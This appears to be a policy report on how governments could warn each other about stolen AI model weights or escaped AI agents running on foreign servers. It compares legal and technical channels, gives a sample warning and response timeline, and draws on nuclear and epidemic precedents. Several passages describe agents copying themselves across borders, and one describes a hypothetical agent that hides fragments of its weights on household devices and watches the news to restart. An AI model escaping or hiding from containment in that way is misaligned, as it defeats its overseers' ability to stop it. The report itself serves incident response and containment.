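The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It has about 80 parties, including the United States but not China or Russia. Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to help immediately with investigations and electronic evidence. This legal duty makes the contact network the strongest of the international channels on paper.

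Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, countries have a stronger duty to respond to requests than to warnings. Article 26 lets a country volunteer information from its own investigations, but the recipient doesn't have to act on it. If the sender also asks the recipient to preserve the data on a particular machine, the recipient must do so quickly unless it has one of a few grounds for refusing. It must then keep the data for at least 60 days while the sender prepares a formal request. A warning sent this way should therefore include a preservation request. Preserving the data doesn't stop the model, so the sender has to ask separately for the model to be stopped.

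Police also need a suspected crime. Stealing weights is plainly one, but the convention's hacking offence requires intent. If an agent copied itself without anyone intending it to, a cautious officer could decide that the case was not a police matter. Nobody will know at first whether a person was responsible, so it would be more sensible to treat the break-in as a suspected crime until someone has ruled out a human culprit.

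The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for a similar 24/7 network. The convention takes effect after 40 states ratify it. China and Russia signed in October 2025, when it opened for signature, but the United States did not. American and Chinese police could therefore end up on separate networks.

All three countries are among INTERPOL's 196 members. Each has a national bureau connected to a secure messaging system that runs 24 hours a day. A bureau can message selected countries, or ask INTERPOL to issue an orange notice, which warns of a serious and imminent threat to public safety. Replies are voluntary. INTERPOL's constitution also bars it from political and military matters, so it would be a poor choice if the suspected thief were an intelligence service.

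### The UN and OSCE directories

The UN's directory of points of contact lists technical and diplomatic officials whom other governments can reach during a serious cyber incident. Groups of UN experts recommended such a directory in 2013 and 2015, as UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) recounts, but it opened only in May 2024. All UN members may join. Russia strongly supports the directory and pressed for improvements in July 2026, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

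*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) gives the best evidence on how well the UN's directory of contacts works. About 120 states had named contacts by mid-2025. Twice a year, the UN sends every contact a test message and asks for confirmation within 48 hours. In 2024, 60–70% replied.

If a randomly chosen government has a 62% chance of being in the directory (120 of 193) and its contact has a 60–70% chance of replying within two days, the chance of a confirmation is only about 40%. Countries with large data centres are probably better prepared. But 48 hours is a long time to wait when Palisade's copies crossed each border in about an hour. A confirmation also shows only that somebody read the message. Argentina's delegate told the July meeting that the directory's success would depend on tests and on states having enough confidence to use it.

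The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has a smaller list of contacts, who have had more practice. Its 57 participating states include the United States and Russia but not China. Pleil reports that all but one have named a contact, up from about 60% in 2015. The OSCE tests the contacts twice a year, allowing 24 hours to confirm contact details and 48 hours to work through a complex cross-border scenario. The response rate is good overall.

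States have also used the OSCE contacts for real incidents. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during one, and Germany shared details of a 2023 attack on a company that ran computer systems for local councils. The Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is quite a close precedent for the case of the hospital in D. But the contacts in both directories are mostly CSIRT staff and diplomats, who would have to ask someone else about an AI model.

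### The AI institutes

Staff at government AI institutes, such as Britain's AISI, are the people best able to judge the warning. An international network of these institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China and Russia were not members. The network's purpose is to develop and compare ways of testing AI models, and in December 2025 it was renamed to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

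An institute that has tested the model, or a similar one, could tell officials in C within hours what the model can do and how much hardware it needs. But the network has no published emergency procedure, and its members generally have no power to seize a machine. They would be most useful advising the CSIRT or police officer handling the warning.

| Channel | Are the US, China and Russia in it? | Main purpose | Must anyone answer? | Evidence on speed | Could staff judge an AI warning? |
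|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National CSIRTs | All three have one | Technical traces, help with incidents | No | Rapid in Tonga's case; varies with trust | The attack, yes; the model, probably not |
| FIRST | US and China; Russia unclear | Contact between response teams | No | No common test | Some company teams could |
| EU CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe | None | Incidents and crises in the EU | Members must cooperate; no general reply time | Practised in June 2026 | With help |
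| Budapest 24/7 contacts | US only | Police requests, preserving evidence | Yes, for requests | Immediate help required | With help |
| UN cybercrime convention contacts | China and Russia signed in 2025 | Police requests | Yes, once in force | Not yet known | With help |
| INTERPOL | All three | Police messages and notices | No | Runs day and night; replies vary | With help |
| UN directory | Open to all three | Serious cyber incidents | No | 60–70% within 48 hours in 2024 | With help |
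| OSCE contacts | US and Russia | Avoiding conflict over cyber incidents | No | 24- and 48-hour tests, good response | With help |
| AI institutes | US only, at its founding | Testing AI models | No | No published emergency procedure | Yes |

### How far a message may travel

The sender also has to decide who else may read the warning. For this, CSIRTs use the labels defined in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The US government adopted the current version in November 2022, according to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023).

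| Label | Who may see the message | Could C's CSIRT tell the host? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients | No |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | No |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Yes, if the team serves that host |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels | Yes, through its security team |
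| CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

For a national CSIRT, "clients" includes everyone it is responsible for protecting, so ordinary AMBER is the natural label for a warning to C. Under AMBER+STRICT, which a nervous sender might choose because it sounds safer, C's team would have to ask permission before telling the only company able to switch the machine off.

AMBER doesn't clearly allow C's team to tell the police, or to warn the next country if the model has already moved there. The protocol requires explicit permission for wider sharing, and the model could spread before C's team gets it. The sender can give that permission in the first message. It can also label parts of the message separately, with GREEN for the server's address and AMBER+STRICT for how the thief got into the developer's systems.

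Under the UN directory's own confidentiality rule, contacts may pass information to third parties only if both sides agree. A host is presumably a third party, so a sender using the directory should consent at the start to sharing the information with the host.

### When the information comes from a company's report

The Traffic Light Protocol is a convention among security teams and doesn't override any law. Freedom-of-information rules still apply, so a label can't guarantee that C will keep the message secret. A label also doesn't permit A's officials to send information that their own law requires them to keep confidential.

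California and the EU limit the sharing of developers' reports abroad. Police may also have to keep evidence from an open investigation secret, and data-protection law can restrict the transfer of names and account details.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies would all benefit from sharing selected information about AI incidents, because a report takes far more effort to produce than to pass on. Their argument is convincing, but an arrangement limited to allies would leave out many of the countries where a stolen model might run.

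Officials can usually share a server address immediately if they send nothing else with it. To let them share more, reporting forms could include a box where the developer consents in advance to the authority sending technical details to the country where the machine is. A developer that has just lost control of its model's weights has strong reason to consent.

### Technical, police or diplomatic

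The technical route is normally the fastest and attracts the least attention. Two CSIRTs can discuss a network address without either government accusing the other of anything. But many CSIRTs can only ask a hosting provider to act, and the logs they exchange may not meet a court's standards for evidence.

Police can often compel the host to hand over records, and they handle evidence in a form that courts accept. They can also keep an investigation quiet, which helps if the thief might move the weights after hearing about it. But a formal request for evidence can take months after the first urgent call. Police may also want to leave a machine running to watch the thief, while the CSIRT wants to shut it down.

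A message from a foreign ministry or an ambassador gets attention from people who can overrule a reluctant agency, but it is also the most likely to look like an accusation. Côte d'Ivoire's delegate warned the UN meeting against premature accusations, which could turn a technical incident into a political crisis. If the suspected thief is C's own government and A decides to say anything, diplomats are the right first choice, because C's CSIRT and police may answer to the people responsible for the theft.

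In most other cases, the CSIRT should send the first message, the police should follow with a preservation request, and the diplomats should know about both in case nobody replies.

### From the United States to Britain

Suppose an American developer discovers at 18:00 on a Friday that its stolen weights are running in a data centre near London, where it is 02:00 on Saturday. The developer tells CISA, which phones the duty officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and then sends the machine's address in a message marked AMBER. The British team calls the host. Meanwhile, the US Justice Department asks its 24/7 police contact in Britain to have the records preserved.

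AISI can then explain the model's capabilities, perhaps after speaking to its American counterpart. If everyone answers, the host could know within an hour or two, although no published drill has tested this sequence. The two embassies need only a short summary.

The weak point is the developer's initial report to CISA. No American law requires the developer to report a theft that has hurt nobody, so CISA hears about it only if the developer volunteers the information. If the developer first takes a weekend to consult its lawyers, that delay would be far longer than any time the two governments could save.

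### When the two governments barely know each other

The machine may instead be in a country with which A has no police treaty, no cooperation between CSIRTs and few diplomatic contacts. Dominioni and Hinkel quote a saying that "in crisis, information flows through trusted networks first", and A has no such network there. The planned US–China incident channel should help, but only for those two countries.

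The UN directory is the best starting point if C belongs to it. The caller gives a name and office, describes the incident, says how urgent it is, and names the agency that will handle the case. The recipient either answers at once or promises to look into it, ideally with an estimate of when it will reply. The two then agree on a channel for the details.

The official in C may suspect a stranger's message is a trick, since someone could use a false warning to get a competitor's server shut down. States have already discussed possible misuse of the directory. Before acting, the official should call back on the number listed in the directory. A can help by sending evidence that C can check for itself, such as the times when the server contacted a victim, and by withholding the developer's name until C has replied.

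A shouldn't wait for the directory's 48 hours to pass. Meanwhile, it can contact the host directly and ask a CSIRT that both sides trust to vouch for the message. If nobody has confirmed receipt after about two hours, A's ambassador should call C's foreign ministry. D also needs a warning by then, because A may never get an answer from C.

### Where a warning is likely to fail

The simplest way for a warning to fail is to go to the wrong office. Contact details go out of date as officials change jobs, and UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023) found that only a few of the organisations running contact networks test how quickly people respond. Even if the details are correct, the contact may be a diplomat who doesn't know which agency can reach a data centre. Dominioni and Hinkel recommend a standing link between each CSIRT and its foreign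 ministry, and a multilingual contact for foreign requests.

A message may also arrive when nobody is at work. An office open 40 hours a week is closed 76% of the time, and a test that allows 48 hours to reply shows little about whether anyone would respond at three in the morning. In July, the agents first took data from Hugging Face on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alert came on a Sunday.

Trying a second channel may not reach anyone new, because many states have listed the same people in the UN directory and their regional network. Vanuatu's delegate said that a handful of officials often run all its channels. If two contacts each had a 65% chance of answering, and their chances were independent, at least one would answer 88% of the time. The chance is lower when both channels lead to the same person. For a small country, phoning again is probably better than writing to the contact listed in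 a third directory.

If someone does answer, they may treat the incident as ordinary malware. This mistake does limited harm at first, because taking an infected server offline stops an AI agent's programs there like any others. But if the official then closes the case, the host may wipe a disk that contained the weights, along with the records showing where another copy went. Something similar happened when PyPI removed the Claude agent's package as ordinary malware.

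Finally, messages sent in parallel can contradict each other. A's CSIRT might report an escaped agent while its police report a theft and its embassy repeats an outdated company statement. C could reasonably wait until A settles on one account. The UN procedure helps because each side names one agency to lead on the incident. A's lead agency should give the case a single reference number for every channel to use, and send any correction to everyone who received the original message.

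## Writing the warning and acting on it

A duty officer in C who receives a warning at night has to decide quickly whom to wake. The first message should be short enough to read out over the phone, whichever channel carries it.

| What to include | Why C needs it |
|---|---|
| What someone saw, and when, in UTC | To find the right entries in the host's logs |
| How sure the sender is, and of what | To choose between a quiet check and an immediate suspension |
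| What the model can do that makes it dangerous | To judge how urgent the case is |
| Network addresses and account names | To find the machine |
| Whether the developer can still stop the model | If it can't, only C or the host can |
| What the sender is asking for | To pass a specific request to the host or police |
| A named person to call back, day or night | To check that the warning is genuine |

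The sender should give separate confidence levels for the attack and for the model's identity, since it may be almost certain about one and only guessing about the other. The description of the model can be two or three lines on whether it can break into other machines, whether it can copy itself, and how much hardware it needs. If the developer can still stop the model, as in an escape, the sender should mainly ask C to save the records and look for programs the agent left behind.

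A label for urgency would also help. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, sort incidents into "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (worth sharing) and "discard" (no foreign response needed). Theft of weights goes into "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt. They consider action before any harm justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. A stolen model usually meets the first and last conditions, but the likely harm depends on what the model can do. They tried the scheme on ten incidents and escalated five, but none of the ten was a theft of weights.

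### What can wait for later reports

The causes of the incident, and who is to blame, can wait for a later report. The UK cyber bill also separates a first report from later ones, but the 24 hours it allows for the first would be too long for a warning between governments.

Bouke proposes a minimum standard for incident reports, based on what he found missing from 22 of them. Most of what the standard requires belongs in the later reports.

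| Item in Bouke's standard | When C needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits | Later |
| Whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and used it | Later |
| What let it out, such as open internet access or an exposed password | Later, unless C's machines have the same weakness |
| How many agents there were, and any channel they shared | At once, because the channel may lead to other machines |
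| Dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure | The first two at once |

The standard is meant to help researchers estimate how often agents escape, so it doesn't include a network address, a request or a phone number. It also doesn't work well for a stolen model, because a thief's copy has no approved task. But it would improve the later reports on escapes. When two readers reviewed the same 22 incidents, they agreed only 55% of the time on whether the agent's task had been feasible. A form with a question about feasibility would avoid this disagreement.

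### What to hold back

Some details would help a thief more than they help C. The sender should not explain how the thief got into the developer's systems until the developer has fixed the weakness. It should also keep secret any questions the developer planted in the model to identify it, since a thief who learned them could train the answers away. A file hash, a short code calculated from a file, is safer to share because nobody can rebuild the weights from it. C can use the hash to recognise an exact copy, but it won't match if the thief has compressed the model or trained it further.

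The sender can't hold back the machine's location, because C can't act without it. This is a serious problem if C is A's rival. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to protect weights on rented chips, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy can run it or train it further at negligible extra cost. C's government could seize the machine as requested and keep the model's weights. There is little experience to go by, since the International AI Safety Report reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

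C may also be afraid to answer if an honest reply could lead to sanctions against a company in C. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the US–China talks going ahead despite accusations of AI theft. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that a US House committee voted 43–0 in April 2026 for a bill against the theft of American models, and it recommends considering trade restrictions on companies that copy models through distillation. A could promise not to use C's reply to impose sanctions.

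A has four main options besides telling C everything:

- **Delay.** This makes sense for a few hours if police are about to arrest the thief. But at 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy a terabyte ten times in a day.
- **A vague warning.** A can report that a server is attacking a hospital without mentioning the weights. C can stop the attack, but nobody in C will know to look for other copies, and investigators may find the file on the disk anyway.
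- **Joint deletion.** A can offer to send experts to watch C erase the file. This takes days to arrange, so the machine has to be offline first.
- **Asking the host directly.** This is the fastest option and involves the fewest people. It works best if the cloud company is based in A or a friendly country. A local host might warn its customer, copy the file itself, or have to tell C's authorities.

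If C is a rival, A should probably send it a vague warning about the attack while asking the host to isolate the machine, then mention the weights once the machine is offline. If people's lives are at risk or copies are spreading, A should tell C everything immediately, because a criminal with a dangerous model is then a bigger problem than a rival with a copy. If C is friendly, A has little reason to hide the weights.

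### What the receiver does

C should acknowledge the message and check the caller through an official directory. Its officials should then ask the host whether the machine exists, who rents it and how heavily its chips are working. They should avoid connecting to the machine themselves, because the thief may notice.

The host should first cut the machine's outside connections, which stops the attack on D, then save the memory and disk, and only then suspend the machine. Switching the machine off before saving its memory would lose everything in it, perhaps including the passwords the intruder was using. Saving the disk makes another copy of the weights, which is what A is worried about. The host can encrypt the saved copy and split the key between the two governments, so that neither can open it alone.

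Suspension stops only one machine. To find others, the host should check the customer's other accounts and look for large outgoing transfers, including ones smaller than the original file, since the thief may have compressed it. C can then ask other hosts. A UK government policy paper reports that ten operators control two-thirds of Britain's live data centre capacity, so calling those ten would be a good start there. Many of them would have to ask their tenants, and the calls would miss small hosts.

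C's report back to A should include what it stopped, what it saved, which foreign addresses received large files, and what it couldn't check.

### The legal powers this needs

C's officials need the power to make a host preserve records, isolate a machine and search for copies. They also need permission to tell A the results. They are probably most likely to lack the power to make a host isolate a machine before anyone has proved a crime.

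British legislators have considered a much larger power. Alex Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill would let ministers acquire powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly reports that the amendment is aimed at "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. According to TechRound, operators would hold emergency exercises, receive notice where possible and be able to challenge an order in the High Court. A-Team Insight reported that the government had not endorsed the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

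One stolen copy running quietly probably wouldn't count as an emergency, and closing a data centre to stop one customer would do more harm than good. It would be more useful if an official could order the host to isolate that customer's machines for 72 hours, and a court could review the order afterwards.

Elsewhere, officials have general plans to draw on. A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative-AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the research organisation CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan left questions about who has the authority to carry it out.

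### Why C can't prove that it deleted the weights

C can show A that it erased a disk, but not that no other copy exists. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) similarly says that removing training data from one store doesn't show that no copies remain in backups, caches or elsewhere.

Technical checks help only partly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that could certify which programs they had run. The certificates could show that C wasn't using the stolen model on its declared chips, but they wouldn't cover a secret computing cluster, and disguised weights would be hard to recognise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult and favours keeping the weights in a few guarded places, which is no longer possible after a theft.

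A should therefore treat a report of deletion as evidence about one machine only and keep looking for the model. Watching C erase the disk still helps, because it prevents the simplest kind of cheating.

### How drastic the response should be

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts ways of containing a model into three classes. It recommends moving to a stronger class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as those measures would cause.

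| Class | Examples | What the measures disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | At most one data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks | Part of a country's critical infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutting down power or factories | Essential supplies, possibly for billions of people |

The stolen model in C needs only Class 0 measures. Palisade's chain of copies is harder to classify. It involved four countries, and according to the framework, a response beyond one data centre will usually have to be much larger, but suspending four rented machines would have ended the chain. The number of countries is therefore a poor guide to how drastic the response should be, although it affects how many governments need a warning.

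The framework separates containing a model from removing it, because leftover copies can start again when the restrictions end. In its hypothetical example, an agent hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing. A model spread out like that would run very slowly, if at all, so an ordinary backup on a second rented machine is a more likely problem. C should keep the customer's accounts frozen until it has finished looking for such a backup.

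Somani and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, focus on preparing for such incidents. They recommend that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, share information about computing resources, and consider mandatory reporting. They say developers should write clear escalation procedures, practise them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want protected channels for employees who report problems. Most of these measures would make the first warning earlier and better. The shared definition is the least urgent, since C can act on a server address without one.

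### Acting inside another country's networks

If C doesn't answer, A may be tempted to break into the server and stop the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that no country could manage a major, widely distributed incident without either getting foreign cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. The scenario began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world. In all four exercises, participants wanted to attack the agents but did not know how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre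 to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The response they wanted also depended on who was responsible. They expected to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI agent had acted alone. If the United States wrongly blamed China and struck a Chinese server, it could lose the cooperation needed to stop the remaining copies.

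*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that a country could in principle take alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that fight the rogue AI. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), Vermeer found that none of the three is reliable and that the side effects could be catastrophic.

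More realistically, A's hackers would delete one file on one server. Even this could destroy evidence, alert the thief, or damage an innocent customer's systems on the same machine. C might see the deletion as an attack, and the Corfu Channel judgment gives C a decent legal argument.

A can do a lot without entering C's networks. The hospital can block the server's address, the developer can cancel stolen passwords, and B's courts can order the cloud company to suspend the machine remotely. Breaking into C's networks is hard to defend unless lives are at risk, these steps have failed, C hasn't answered, and A is sure it has the right machine. Even then, A should stop the model without erasing the disk and tell C at the same time.

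### A warning written out in full

This invented warning is about a stolen model in the A/B/C/D example. A and C are on reasonable terms. A's CSIRT withholds the developer's name until C replies. The network address is reserved for examples.

> TLP:AMBER. You may also share this with the host, your police, and the CSIRT of any country the model has reached.
>
> From: National CSIRT of A. Case A-117. Sent Monday 10:00 UTC. Urgency: escalate.
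>
> What we saw: On Friday between 21:10 and 23:25 UTC, someone copied about 1 terabyte of AI model weights from a developer in A to a machine at 203.0.113.25. Since Monday 06:40 UTC, the same machine has been sending commands to a hospital in D. The hospital has lost its appointment system. We know of no injured patients.
>
> Location: The cloud company, based in B, has confirmed that the machine is in its data centre in your country.
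>
> Confidence: We are about 95% sure that this machine is attacking the hospital and about 80% sure that it is running the stolen model. We don't know who is renting it or whether a person is directing the model.
>
> What the model can do: It can find and exploit weaknesses in common business software. In tests, it has copied itself to other machines. It needs at least eight data centre chips. We are assuming that the thief has weakened its safeguards.
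>
> Who can stop it: Only the host or your authorities can. The developer can't.
>
> What we ask: Please have the host cut the machine's outside connections, save its memory and disk, and suspend it, in that order. Please also keep the records for at least 60 days and send us the destination of any transfer over 200 gigabytes since Friday. Please don't run the model or alert the customer.
>
> Who else knows: The CSIRT of D and the cloud company have the address.
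>
> Call back: You can reach our duty officer at any hour on our number in the UN directory, quoting A-117.

If C were a rival, the first version could begin with the attack on the hospital and leave out the theft. The confidence figures are estimates, so C should be able to ask how A reached them.

The times below are targets that the two governments could agree on in advance.

| Hours after the warning | What should happen |
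|---|---|
| 0 | A phones C's duty officer, then sends the message |
| 0.5 | C calls back and gives its own case number |
| 1 | The host cuts the machine's outside connections |
| 2 | If C hasn't answered, A's ambassador calls C's foreign ministry |
| 4 | The host has saved the memory and disk and suspended the machine |
| 12 | C sends the addresses that received large files, and A warns those countries |
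| 24 | C sends a first written report, and A names the developer |
| 48 | Experts from both sides compare the file with the developer's records |
| 72 | C reports what it stopped, saved and couldn't check, and the two sides agree on what to do with the copy |

The gap between one hour and four leaves time to save about a terabyte of data at 1 gigabit per second. If the host finds a transfer to another country before the 12-hour mark, C should report it immediately.

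### Rehearsing it and measuring the results

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with published models, calls for joint drills and response protocols among several countries. Chatham House suggests that a UN technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Either would be easier to design if two countries tried it first.

RAND's format is an easy way to start because it needs only ten to 16 people, two hours and no preparation. But the four exercises simulated a meeting of one government, so nobody played a foreign official who might refuse to help. A version for A and C should include both CSIRTs, a police officer, a diplomat and someone from a cloud company. The first round could begin with an attack by an unknown model, and the second could reveal that the model's weights were stolen and have reached another country.

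The two governments could test whether anyone answers the phone at night, which a tabletop discussion won't show. They could put a terabyte of random numbers on a rented machine in C, with the host's consent, and send a warning about it at an unannounced time. They should state clearly in the message that it is a drill, so that nobody mistakes it for a warning of a real theft.

| What to measure | Evidence so far | Target in the example |
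|---|---|---|
| Time to detect: from the event to its discovery | 8.3 days at OpenAI; 54 days in the Australian portal case | Set by the developer |
| Time to notify: from discovery to the first warning | Three days before Anthropic began contacting its victims | 1 hour |
| Time to a first answer | 60–70% of contacts within 48 hours in UN tests | 30 minutes |
| Time to suspension, from the warning | No public cross-border case; OpenAI took 5.5 hours after its alert to begin shutting down its own tests | 4 hours |

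The Australian figure comes from Bouke, who dates the event to 18 June and its detection to 11 August. Disclosure followed on 24 September, 44 days after detection.

Governments should record these times separately. In the invented case, nearly 61 hours pass between the start of the theft and the warning, and only four between the warning and the suspension. Even if C responded instantly, the total would fall by only about 6%. The rest depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft and reports it.

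The results should include unanswered messages, because an average of the replies would leave them out. A few drills should use a forged warning about an innocent customer. Otherwise C could get an excellent score by suspending every machine that anyone complained about.

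## How states have disclosed nuclear accidents and epidemics

There is no public record of a government warning another about a stolen AI model or an escaped agent. The best evidence of what governments would do comes from nuclear accidents and epidemics, which treaties require them to report. In both cases, governments have often said nothing until someone abroad noticed.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 01:23 on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radiation from Chernobyl. Because they had received no warning, the Swedes thought their own plant might be leaking and evacuated about 600 workers, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*.

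The Swedish embassy in Moscow then told Soviet officials that a severe accident had probably happened in the southwest of their country. According to the Kyiv Post, the officials denied it, and they still did not confirm it when asked again that afternoon. Time reported that the Soviet denials to Scandinavian governments lasted six hours. At 21:00, about 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that a commission was dealing with it.

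The statement didn't say when the accident had happened, how much radiation had escaped or which way it was heading. UPI (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never acknowledged a nuclear accident before, and that the United States had apparently received no diplomatic notice of this one.

### The 1986 convention

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the treaty that states adopted in Vienna five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The treaty applies when an accident at a listed type of facility or activity releases radioactive material, or probably will. The release must also be one that has crossed or could cross a border in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

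The treaty requires the country responsible to notify the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", but sets no deadline in hours. The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The country can send this notice before it has established the cause. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount of radioactive material released, the weather, its radiation measurements and the measures it has taken to protect people. Each party must also keep a point of contact available at all times.

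The list covers reactors, fuel plants, radioactive waste, and civilian uses of radioactive materials, but not nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents. The treaty doesn't explain why it leaves out weapons, but the location and cause of a weapons accident are military secrets, and the nuclear powers would probably not have accepted a duty to reveal them. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

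### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told the Ring of Five, an informal network of scientists in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air in Milan. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear reactors and is not normally present in the air. Within hours, the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway had reported it too. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) gives the chronology.

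Five days later, the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for their measurements and any known source. They all sent data, but none declared an accident. On 13 October, the IAEA shared the results with governments only, and someone later leaked them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

On 9 October, officials in two Russian regions ruled out a release of ruthenium-106 there. On 21 November, Russia's weather service said it had measured the isotope in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak, a nuclear complex in that area, denied being the source, and Russian officials later suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up. Masson and colleagues analysed more than 1,100 air measurements and rejected the satellite theory. They concluded that the ruthenium came from a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak.

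European regulators also traced the release to the area between the Volga and the Urals. They asked to take measurements on site, but Russia did not agree, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice in 2018 without agreeing on a source.

Russia could not easily rely on the exemption for weapons. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, found that the ruthenium was consistent with civilian nuclear activity, and the convention covers civilian reprocessing plants. Russia could better argue that the cloud was harmless abroad, since even Europe's highest reading, in Romania, posed no danger to health. But the convention applies if a release *may* be significant for another country, and the plant's operators could hardly have known at the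 start that this one would not be.

The American AI laws similarly leave the developer to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report.

The scientists' network was faster than the governments because its members already knew each other and were not accusing anyone. Security staff at developers and cloud companies could share technical traces of unknown AI agents in the same way, before anyone knows whose agents they are.

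### The Nyonoksa explosion of 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Two days later, Rosatom said that the accident involved "isotopic power sources". American analysts thought that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm this, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019).

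When the IAEA contacted it, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. But the convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and doesn't require it to be peaceful, so Russia's argument conflicts with the text if the missile contained a reactor. Russia had a better case if the missile contained only a battery powered by radioactive isotopes, because the convention covers isotopes only for civilian purposes and for power in space. Outsiders couldn't be sure which it contained. Russia also said that local radiation was back at its natural level. If no significant amount could have crossed a border, Russia had no duty to report in either case.

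Other countries had trouble checking. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has a worldwide network of radiation sensors, but each country operates the stations on its own territory. The first Russian stations stopped sending data two days after the explosion. Webb reports that by 13 August only two of the seven were sending data, while *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, puts the number that stopped at four. Russia blamed network problems and said sending the data was voluntary. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst interviewed by DW, thought Russia had cut off the data to hide information about the release. The timing makes this quite likely, though nobody has proved it.

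Like Russia's sensors, a developer's logs belong to the party that may have something to hide. An outside assessor or a cloud company could keep a second copy, so the evidence would survive even if the developer or its government stayed silent.

### The 1971 agreement between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that the two governments feared that a technical failure, human error or unauthorised act could start a nuclear war.

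The two rivals could accept this duty because an unexplained detonation could look like an attack, so a warning would also protect the sender. The agreement also required each side to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of war. This duty applied even if the side reporting the objects didn't know the cause.

The agreement was so narrow that it did not require the Soviet Union to report Chernobyl, which involved no weapon. It is also hard to judge how well the duty worked, because governments would normally keep such messages secret. A similar agreement for AI would help if an American agent escaped into a Chinese military network, since the United States would want China to know that the escape was an accident. It would help less with a stolen model running quietly on a rented machine, because nobody would mistake that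 for the start of a war.

### SARS and the 24-hour rule

The first known case of SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a new virus, occurred in southern China on 16 November 2002. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, received an early alert on 27 November from a system that monitors online media. WHO asked China for details, but the government dismissed the request. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia.

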